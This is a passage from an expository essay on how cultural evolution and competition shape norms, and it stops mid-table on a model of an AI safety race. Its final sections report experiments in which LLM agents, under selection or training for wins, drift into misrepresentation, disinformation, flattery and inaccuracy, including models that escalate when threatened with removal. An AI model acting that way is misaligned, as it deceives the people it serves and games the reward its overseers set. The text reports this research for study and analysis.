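The power to exclude people can also serve the few who hold it. Where a local elite makes most of the rules, Ostrom expects the rules to benefit mainly the elite, and others to stop obeying them. On the Kirindi Oya irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka, under British rule, the officials who enforced the water rules received a share of the farmers' crop. This gave them a reason to manage the water well, but they were still beholden to the larger landowners. Some were strict and fair, but many neglected their duties or took sides. Alexander's worry that institutions can fall into traps of their own applies to villages as much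 as to national governments.

### Problems as large as the world

All countries share one atmosphere. If they all lived under a single climate agreement, there would be no other group with a better agreement to copy or join. Competition between groups could not then offset the advantage that countries would gain by defecting.

Selection between groups also requires some groups to fail. In the model from *Cultural Group Selection of Sustainable Institutions*, populations often collapse and only a small fraction last. Sustainable institutions spread because the survivors have them. These institutions depend on clearly marked groups, each with exclusive use of a resource it can defend. Everyone shares one climate, so people can't learn which institutions protect it by watching other groups collapse, and they have to get the design right by other means.

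Agreement is also harder to reach across a large area. San Bernardino County, California, is larger than some American states and has fifteen groundwater basins. In 1966 a water agency went to court to settle everyone's water rights at once, treating the county as a single basin with a single problem. Large and small users disagreed about nearly everything, including whether some areas were short of water, and the case ended in 1974 without a settlement. Users of several basins nearer Los Angeles had resolved similar conflicts by working on smaller areas first.

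Countries can likewise start with smaller agreements and join them together, as Ostrom's last principle suggests. This works best when members can keep outsiders from profiting. The countries behind the global minimum tax, for example, could tax profits that a haven left untaxed. It is harder when the benefit reaches everyone. If ten countries cut their emissions, the others get the same slightly cooler climate without cutting theirs, and may win business from the ten. A safety agreement among only some AI companies could have the same weakness.

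## Can cultural evolution make norms worse?

Cultural evolution spreads whatever people copy, and people don't always copy what is good for them or their group. Scientists, for example, learn many of their methods from successful scientists. If success depends on publishing a lot, methods that produce many papers will spread, whether or not the papers are right.

### Laboratories that publish more

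Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, tested this argument with a simulation of 100 laboratories, none of which ever cheats. They test new ideas, of which one in ten is true, and can publish a new result only if it is positive. Each laboratory has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which stands for everything scientists do to avoid fooling themselves. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. In each period, a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. In the main version it detects a true effect 80% of the time, and it mistakes a false idea for a true one with probability

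α = 0.8/(1 + 0.2*e*).

The laboratories start with an effort of 75. The table applies these formulas to three levels of effort.

| Effort | False ideas that test positive | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75** | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| **15** | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| **1** | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one. It makes more true discoveries, about 8 per 100 periods compared with 5, but it also publishes 60 false ones, and readers can't tell which are which.

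In the simulation, an old laboratory closes in every period and a new one opens, copying the methods of the most successful of ten laboratories picked at random, with occasional small changes. Over a million periods, effort collapsed and false discoveries became common without anyone having to change their mind, as with the rats that gave up art.

Scientists could try to stop this by repeating each other's studies. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, laboratories could always publish a replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort fell more slowly but still reached the bottom, even when half of all studies were replications. Many careless laboratories suffered heavy losses, but a few escaped by luck and outperformed all the careful ones. New laboratories copied the top performers, so carelessness spread even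 though careful laboratories could do better on average.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation and found a mistake in the original program that had kept a laboratory's tendency to replicate studies from affecting its success. After they corrected it, replications took over almost completely for a while because they were easier to publish. But laboratories did them carelessly, and effort ended up as low as before.

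Scientists are under pressure to publish. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications when they were hired, while those hired in 2013 had 22. To see whether methods had suffered, Smaldino and McElreath looked at statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had too little power. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was only 24%, and it had not risen over time.

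Half a century of advice had apparently made no difference, which is hard to explain if scientists were simply unaware of it. However, the reviews found no improvement, whereas the simulation produces a decline. Their findings would also be the same if scientists knowingly chose small studies because those are quicker to publish. A separate model by Higginson and Munafò makes a prediction closer to the data. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, laboratories in that model do best by running small studies with a power of 10% to 40%.

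Smaldino and McElreath accept that plenty of good science survives, partly because many hiring committees look at quality as well as quantity. But careful scientists can't rely on competition between groups to protect them. Reliable knowledge helps everyone, including careless laboratories, so a group that produces it doesn't necessarily win more jobs.

Funders may be able to help. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) added research grants to the model. The most practical of the successful schemes was a lottery open only to laboratories whose methods met a minimum standard. A careless laboratory then runs out of money, however much it has published. The lottery worked best when journals also published negative results and reviewers caught more errors. Without funding that rewarded rigour,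 those two reforms still reduced published false findings, but they did less to improve laboratories' methods. The lottery works only if funders can recognise careless work, which is difficult, though probably easier than ranking every laboratory by quality.

### A custom that no family could drop alone

Footbinding lasted in China for about a thousand years. Families bent the toes of girls aged about six to eight under the sole and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night to shape it into a bow about four inches long. The practice crippled women, and perhaps one girl in ten died from it.

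*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) argues that footbinding began at the imperial court as a way to keep women faithful. Families who hoped to marry their daughters upward copied it, and the families below copied them. Bound feet also became smaller over time, because a smaller foot suggested a better family. The evidence for the original motive is thin, but the custom did spread down from the court. Families adopted a practice that harmed their own children because they copied the people with the highest status.

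Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, but footbinding hardly needed it, because parents expected that a daughter with natural feet would not find a good husband. Some parents bound their daughters' feet even though they thought the custom was useless. China's Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, but the ban failed completely.

Mackie treats footbinding as a coordination problem. Suppose *p* is the share of other families who have stopped, and a family scores 2*p* if it binds its daughters' feet and 9*p* − 3 if it doesn't. The score for binding rises slightly with *p* because bound feet stand out more when they are rare. When everyone binds, each family scores 0. A family that stops alone scores −3, but if everyone stopped, each would score 6.

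If slightly more than a third of the families stop together, each of them scores above 0, which is better than before. But binding still scores higher than natural feet until *p* passes 3/7, or about 43%, so a member would gain by breaking the agreement. A public promise helps because a family that broke it would be disgraced. Members also have a reason to campaign, since each recruit gives their children more people to marry. Suppose the campaign persuades everyone to value binding one point less and natural feet one point more. Natural feet then score higher once *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. More families than that have already promised to stop, so the rest stop too. The pact on Alexander's lake has no such threshold, because an owner always gains $299 by leaving it.

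Missionaries founded the first association against foot-binding in 1874 for their converts. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so the daughters could still find husbands. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, 99% of women had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919.

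The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the associations deserve much credit. The people she surveyed almost never remembered hearing a campaign against footbinding. She found that footbinding was more common where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as making cloth at home, and argues that it declined when factories made cloth more cheaply. Mackie thinks the two explanations are compatible. His model supports this, because cheap cloth would have made binding less attractive, which could have tipped families towards natural feet without any promises. The speed of the change is therefore good evidence that families faced a coordination problem, but weaker evidence that the associations solved it.

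Mackie expected the same method to work against female genital cutting in Africa. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish the practice, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned it for their own daughters. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal had invented a similar pledge without having heard of his theory. He reported that the pledge succeeded in the village of Malicounda and that nearby villages began to make their own.

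### Robin Hanson on cultural drift

Opponents of footbinding could tell people that no other country did it. The economist Robin Hanson fears that the world is losing the variety that makes such comparisons possible. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that norms now change with little selection to guide them, which may leave cultures worse adapted. He calls this process cultural drift.

In his account, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three hundred years ago. War, famine and disease put them under constant pressure, and neighbours quickly replaced any that developed harmful norms. Nations then absorbed the peasant cultures, and national elites merged into something close to a single world culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so norms have more to adapt to, and people admire activists who change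 norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

To see why the number of cultures matters, suppose each culture has a 10% chance of adopting some disastrous norm in the next century. With a thousand independent cultures, about 900 will avoid it and can replace or teach the others. With only one, there is a 10% chance that everyone will have the norm, with nobody left to copy.

Hanson worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as those about marriage and children. He does not worry about technology or business methods, because one person or firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. His main example is falling birth rates, since healthy species don't normally shrink in times of peace and plenty. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups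 such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), whose numbers double about every twenty years, would eventually dominate. A group of one million that kept growing at that rate would pass eight billion in about 260 years.

The historical claim in this argument is doubtful. If conflict between groups usually spreads norms as slowly as the estimates from New Guinea imply, neighbours did not quickly replace cultures that had harmful norms, and societies must have corrected those norms in other ways, such as copying and deliberate reform.

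### Explaining the fall in birth rates

In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson lists nine other explanations for low birth rates. For example, habits that used to produce large families no longer do, because contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children and pensions support people who would once have depended on their children in old age.

Hanson replies that healthy cultural evolution would correct these habits sooner. He asked five AI language models how much faster, and the median answer was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. These figures are guesses. Contraception would probably have reduced births in a world of many cultures too, at least at first. Low birth rates therefore show that norms haven't adapted to new conditions, but not that cultural evolution has weakened.

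The predicted end of innovation is also uncertain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who had interviewed Hanson, points out that the economist whose model Hanson relies on did not intend it as a forecast. It also quotes Boyd, who thinks universities and other specialised institutions have made scientific progress less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that AI could keep the economy growing if it becomes cheap and capable enough before the population falls too far. He doubted that this would happen in time, but recent progress in AI makes his doubt much less convincing, though more capable AI wouldn't necessarily fix the norms.

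### Adaptive for whom?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that selection could be said to have worked if the Amish replace today's liberal societies. It adds that the losses Hanson fears, such as the loss of liberalism, are bad mainly from the point of view of his own culture. Hanson answers that a culture can achieve nothing in the distant future if it has died out. Anyone who wants their values to last therefore has a reason to care whether their culture is adaptive.

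But being adaptive is then only a means to an end. If people had to give up gender equality to raise the birth rate, the surviving culture might not be one they wanted to save. Someone who cares mostly about the welfare of people alive today could also reasonably accept a smaller population.

### Changing norms by argument

People can also examine a norm and decide it is harmful, as the opponents of footbinding did. Hanson argues in *Reason's Overreach* that this works only where people have enough data. They can learn a lot about visible choices that many people make often, but much less about rare ones. A society that changes how it raises children may not see all the consequences for generations.

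Alexander gives a small example of the danger in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). He can't do difficult intellectual work with another person in the room. Someone could out-argue him by pointing out that the other person might be silent and that he could face the other way, but he still wouldn't get any work done. A habit can be useful even if the person who has it can't defend it. Alexander would find out within a day that the argument was wrong, but a whole society could take much longer.

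Bad norms can also be hard to recognize when everyone follows them. Mackie describes Sudanese women who had undergone the most severe form of genital cutting and told an interviewer that urinating was "normal" for them. When she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. Every woman they knew had been through the same thing, so they had nothing to compare it with. Reformers in China, by contrast, could compare their country with others. Cultural variety therefore gives people evidence to use in arguing against bad norms, which is a reason to value it even if Hanson's forecasts are wrong.

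### Too much competition or too little?

Alexander fears that competition will become so strong that nobody can keep a value that doesn't help them win, while Hanson fears that it has become so weak that cultures can keep norms that will eventually destroy them. Both expect people to lose things they care about. Alexander thinks slack protects values, but Hanson thinks it lets bad norms survive.

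Alexander and Hanson could both be right, because Alexander's examples mostly involve competitors within one society, while Hanson's argument is about competition between whole cultures. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, science has both problems. Laboratories compete intensely, but they all belong to one system that rewards publications, and no rival system that rewards careful work can outgrow it. In terms of Price's equation, cooperators have a large disadvantage within the group, and there is no variation between groups to make up for it.

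Competition between cultures would be hard to increase without great losses. Hanson considers reviving poverty, war and disease, but acknowledges that this would do severe harm. He also considers dividing the world into many insular groups, but thinks this would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation.

### AI and the range of ideas

By contrast, *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which boundaries between groups can speed up innovation in the long run by preserving variety.

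Everyone in the model tries to learn a skill from the most skilled person they can find. Most do worse than that person, but results vary, and occasionally someone does better and becomes the person the next generation learns from. People can use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing the work themselves, or as a substitute that does most of the work. Either use makes their errors smaller on average but their results more alike. Both effects are larger when AI is a substitute.

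Suppose that without AI the typical error, α, is 5 points and the spread of results, β, is 1. In one of the paper's examples, AI as a complement reduces the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while AI as a substitute halves both. With the bell-like but lopsided distribution that the model uses, the average person scores −α + 0.58β relative to the person they copied, and the best of *N* people scores about β(ln *N* + 0.58) − α. For a population of 1,000:

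| | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| **AI as a complement** | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| **AI as a substitute** | −2.2 | +1.2 |

In the simulation, people who use AI as a substitute do better on average than their neighbours, so their neighbours copy them. Once everyone has switched, the best person improves by only 1.2 points per generation instead of 3.1, and everyone who learns from that person does worse than they could have. Populations that adopt AI as a substitute are ahead at first, but those that use it as a complement overtake them after 18 generations.

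The substitute strategy took over whenever people could learn from anyone. When Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups and 85% of contacts were within a group, the complement strategy could spread instead, because groups that used it had time to pull ahead before the substitute strategy reached them. With other settings, the complement strategy could spread only if more than about 90% of learning took place within the group. Few professions are that closed, and the internet makes such boundaries harder to maintain.

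Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. Language models tend to produce more uniform writing than people do, but nobody has measured the effect over many generations of learners. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI lets people learn and experiment more quickly. If each generation took half as long, the populations in the table that used AI as a substitute would improve as quickly as a population without AI, by about 2.5 points in the time of one full-length generation. AI systems that make their own discoveries could also add new variety, which the model cannot represent.

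## What happens to norms when AI agents compete and learn from one another?

Researchers can replace the simple imitators in earlier models of cultural evolution with language models, which can read a rule, argue about it, break it and write advice for their successors. This lets researchers watch selection act on behaviour they did not program. In these experiments, an agent is a language model that acts by itself in a game or market. An agent's behaviour can change because someone rewrites its instructions, trains the model further or switches to a different model.

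### Selection on instructions

A population of agents can lose a standard even if no agent responds to an incentive. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 2026). The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one and gave it a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

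One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another charged them one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. In a third version, nobody earned or paid anything, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. The agents never learned the rules of their market or how well they had done. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | Fine for errors | Charge per token | No selection |
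|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers, round 1** | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| **Correct answers, round 25** | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| **Tokens per answer, round 1** | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| **Tokens per answer, round 25** | 443 | 160 | 383 |

A typical agent at the start would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. An agent that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units a round after fines (500 × 0.63 − 100), and one that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units after the token charge. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. Models usually have to write out the steps to get a long multiplication right, but the token charge favoured prompts that told them not to. One prompt from the final rounds began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single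 founder.

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because accurate answers cost more to produce and the market paid the same whether or not answers were accurate. Careful methods disappeared from Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories for a similar reason. The first market shows that selection can raise a standard just as quickly when the market pays for it. Some of that improvement may have come from the rewording, since accuracy also rose without selection, but with only ten runs that rise could be chance.

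Accuracy in this experiment is a standard of work rather than a norm, because the agents couldn't observe or judge each other. A buyer who checked the answers would stop paying for wrong ones, so the result applies best to work that buyers can't or don't check.

### Winning customers, voters and attention

A company can also train a model on whatever wins. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played these people using short biographies, some of which described fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the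 winning message.

The table covers one of their two training methods, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about each message. The gain is the trained model's share of the audience's choices when it competed with its untrained version, minus 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, detected a problem.

| | Gain in percentage points | Problem | Before | After |
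|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
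| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten measures got worse. The study's best-known figure, a 189% rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. "Disinformation" here means any number that the source did not contain. For example, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78.

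Some of the other changes may be noise. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, is weak evidence. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times, and flagged 18, 26 and 26 of them before training and 28, 26 and 26 after it. The study's summary also pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from a different training method. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

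Every prompt told the model to stay faithful to the product description, biography or news story, but the problems still became more common. The researchers did not train any models without these instructions for comparison, so the instructions may still have helped.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell an invented feature from a real one. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Real shoppers can return a product or leave a bad review. But 38 people who compared Llama's pitches with no way to check them also preferred the trained version, in 56% of 925 choices.

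The experiment covers only the first step of a race to the bottom. A trained model gained an advantage over an untrained one, but the researchers did not let rivals respond. If every seller trained its model this way, the advantage might disappear while the misrepresentation remained, just as families spent their extra income bidding up the price of the same houses.

Competitive pressure can change agents' behaviour without any training. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025), four leading models of mid-2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a task over several rounds. In one version, the prompt added that only one agent could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model scored the agents for boasting, personal attacks, alarmist language and flattery. On persuasive essays, the threat raised the average score for these behaviours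 from 0.27 to 1.18 and lowered a measure of factual accuracy from 0.50 to 0.26. On research questions with a definite answer, the behaviour score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19.

When a neutral judge commented on the quality of each proposal, the score for the essays fell to 0.71. A judge who favoured particular agents made them flatter him more. In questionnaires afterwards, the models often described their own behaviour as too competitive, and most praised their rivals. Similarly, the traders went on cancelling vaccine donations while they still thought it inappropriate. However, a language model prompted with a fight for survival may just produce the kind of dialogue that usually goes with one, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a response to the incentive.

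### When generosity survives copying

Copying successful agents can also spread cooperation, if cooperating makes agents more successful. The best-known early test, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced.

Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the researchers paired them at random, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, who received twice the amount given. The agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if every donor gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything. No two agents met twice, so a donor couldn't expect the recipient to return the favour. But donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner had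 given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

After each generation's last round, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, average earnings rose for Claude, changed little for Gemini and fell for GPT-4o. Even for Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This looks like a coordination problem in which cooperation takes hold only if initial giving is above some threshold, although five runs are too few to locate one.

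Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up units to take away twice as many from a recipient. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters and tended to earn more than they did without this option. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and earned much less. This resembles the difference between the cities where punishment raised contributions and those where people punished contributors.

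Selection may not fully explain Claude's generosity. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often gave less. Each model may have been drifting towards its own usual level of giving, regardless of which agents survived. Pilgrim and colleagues included their version without selection to rule out this kind of explanation.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small recent models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games, some that put the group first and others that put the agent first. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into computer code, which played the game without further help from the model.

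The researchers simulated 512 users, each of whom picked a model and an attitude, either collective or selfish. After each set of games, users compared earnings with someone else and were more likely to copy that person's choice if it had earned more. This preference was weak, since even a user with the lowest possible earnings who met one with the highest switched only 73% of the time, and 50% would mean no preference. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% when total earnings are as low as the game allows and 100% when they are as high as possible.

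| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributing to a shared project** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Averting a disaster, if at least half contribute** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Harvesting a shared resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups helped when groups had four members. If half of all users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four will contain only collective users, and those groups do very well. Groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of collective users.

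In the shared project, that can only be part of the explanation. Each contribution doubles in value, so for unconditional contributors to spread, the condition *F* > *c*/*b* requires more than half of the variation in behaviour to lie between groups. When groups of four form at random, the share is only about a quarter. The strategies must therefore have included some protection against exploitation, and many did. The collective strategies from Claude and GPT typically contributed if at least one of the other three players had done so in the previous round.

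Players in larger groups also had a stronger temptation to defect. Each group split its doubled contributions equally among its members, so a contributor got back half of what she gave in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. The collapse in large groups therefore reflects both this stronger temptation and the difficulty of responding to one defector among 63 other players.

In the shared project, welfare stayed high even if the whole group used Gemini's selfish strategies, while GPT's selfish strategies brought it close to its minimum. Yet 65% of users in groups of 64 ended up with GPT's selfish strategies and only 16% with Gemini's. A developer that makes its model behave better in such games may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, at least if users care only about their own earnings.

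### Voting on a limit

Groups of agents can also make rules, as Ostrom's villagers did. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had agents fish from a shared lake. The agents didn't know how the fish stock grew or how their effort would affect their long-run catch. They could give up some of their own resources to punish each other, see how well a few others were doing, and vote each round on a rule for the whole group. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

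The researchers then tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B with parts of this system removed. Groups lasted an average of 16 rounds with neither voting nor information about others' success, 18 with information alone, and 27 with voting alone.

Learning from others helped so little because the agent with the biggest catch this week may be the one depleting the lake's fish. When agents vote, they all consider the same limit, and it also applies to the agent who proposed it. Among groups that started with selfish instructions, those that could vote but couldn't see who was doing best lasted 38 rounds on average and did better than those that could do both.

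The benefit depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted only 17 rounds, while the other two models' groups lasted 32. Caution could also end a run, because some groups with altruistic instructions caught so few fish when stocks were plentiful that an agent starved. Alanya's fishers took years to find workable rules, and 50 rounds may not give agents enough time to correct a bad rule.

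AI agents can form shared conventions without central direction. In a 2025 paper, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had pairs of agents choose a name from a list and rewarded them if they chose the same one. The agents knew only about their own recent games, yet whole populations settled on a single name. A large enough minority that always used a different name could then overturn the convention.

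The agents faced the railway problem with names instead of track gauges, and the result fits Young's theory. It provides little evidence about norms that require sacrifice, since agents gave up nothing by using the common name. But it shows that a small organised group could change the conventions of a population of agents, for better or worse. Anyone who can run many copies of a model could create such a group.

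### Agents with instructions to be kind

If a few agents can change a convention, it matters how many of them hold a particular value. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 agents running GPT-4o. They chose ten values, including benevolence, power and tradition, from a list that psychologists use, and wrote prompts that strengthened or weakened one value at a time.

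The agents worked in three factories, which divided their output equally among the workers. They could also give each other resources, attack each other and raise new members. Food was scarce. If the 25 agents had spread evenly across the factories, they would have produced about 17 units of food a day but needed about 25.

Communities without benevolence quickly collapsed. Zhang and colleagues used the simulated histories to estimate the size to which each kind of community tended to return and the size below which it tended to die out. The gap between these sizes was about 19 members when the agents' values were unchanged, but only about five without benevolence. Much of the damage appeared even when only about a quarter of the agents had the prompt that weakened benevolence.

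Other results were less intuitive. Stronger power-seeking was associated with more betrayal and deception, but also with more cooperation, perhaps because agents need allies to mount an attack. Weakening tradition made communities more stable. Stronger benevolence made agents more likely to flatter each other.

These prompts were closer to orders than to real values, because the next prompt could cancel them. Strengthening one value this way may also change others. GPT-5 classified the agents' behaviour, and its standard for what counts as deception may be similar to GPT-4o's. The experiment does show that a group's survival can depend on a disposition that might look like a minor matter of style in a test of a single agent. However, all agents in the main experiments had the same prompt, and they did not copy the values of those who did well, so the results don't show whether benevolence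 would last under selection.

### What spread, what paid and who could see

| | What spread | What paid | Could others see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilgrim and colleagues, token charge** | Prompts | Short answers | No | Accuracy collapsed |
| **El and Zou** | Winning messages, through training | The audience's approval | No | Most problems grew |
| **Vallinder and Hughes** | Written strategies | Units kept or received | Yes, for up to three rounds | One model of three learned to cooperate |
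| **Willis and colleagues** | A choice of model and attitude | Earnings | Only how many had cooperated | Cooperation collapsed in large groups |
| **Gupta and colleagues** | Lessons from others' results, and a rule | Fish | For a few others at a time | The rule helped more than the lessons |

Standards fared worst where nobody could see a breach, but these experiments also differ in their models, games and rewards. Vallinder and Hughes provide better evidence that visibility matters, because they varied it within their own game. When they showed donors only the recipient's last gift, and not the earlier gifts in the chain, Claude's cooperation weakened and Gemini's small gains disappeared.

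The earlier links matter because a donor who refuses to give may be selfish or may be punishing someone who was, and an observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which. Agents that punish selfishness then get a bad reputation for it, so punishing hurts them more than it needs to. The agents on the lake, by contrast, could see who was catching the most fish, but until they had agreed on a limit, they couldn't judge whether anyone was catching too many.

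Seeing each other's wrong answers would not have kept agents accurate in the market that charged by the token, because none of them could do anything about a rival's errors. For a norm to hold, those who break it have to lose money, partners or customers. The researchers imposed that loss in the market with fines, while agents in the donor game imposed it themselves by giving less to those who had been stingy.

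### From small games to deployed agents

Agents already damage shared resources outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention that programs gathering training data for language models sent some small code-hosting websites so many requests that the sites went offline. The programs' operators were competing for data, and the harm fell on the websites' owners.

The experiments are still a poor guide to how often such things will happen, partly because in most of them every agent in a group ran the same model. Han, Leibo and colleagues point out in their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that real agents vary widely, deal with people as well as each other, and work under laws that change in response to them. Agents that belong to one company may also act together. The company could change the behaviour of a million agents overnight with one update, for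 good or ill, whereas a change spread by imitation would have to pass from user to user.

A few cooperative humans might also help to stabilise cooperation in a large population of agents, though this is an open question that none of the experiments above tested. Han and colleagues describe experiments with the roles reversed, in which a few simple programs that always cooperated helped to stabilise cooperation among humans.

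Language models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about these games. A model that cooperates in a donor game may be repeating what textbooks recommend, and might not recognise the same dilemma in a dispute over restaurant bookings. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs from their agents partly for this reason.

Finally, the researchers chose the rules of selection, removing bankrupt agents on schedule and letting users copy anyone who earned more. Real users may stay with a familiar product, and companies can refuse to let customers train a model for certain purposes. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job, although it accepted the ones for sales and social media. But such a rule binds only that company's customers. Qwen and Llama are free to download, and El and Zou trained both to win elections.

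## Are AI companies racing to the bottom on safety?

A company that develops AI more carefully than its rivals gives them time to get ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version of this problem, in which only the first team to build a very powerful AI matters.

### The winner's caution sets the risk

In the model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with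 an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds that amount of risk to the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so every team chooses

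*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own to just under *s* − Δ to overtake. It would then get about *s* − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without being overtaken. A larger lead therefore lets the leader be more careful. If the lead is small, the leader has to take nearly as many risks as the runner-up would.

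Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case where each team knows only its own capability. The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 2, so capability can affect a team's score twice as much as precautions can.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
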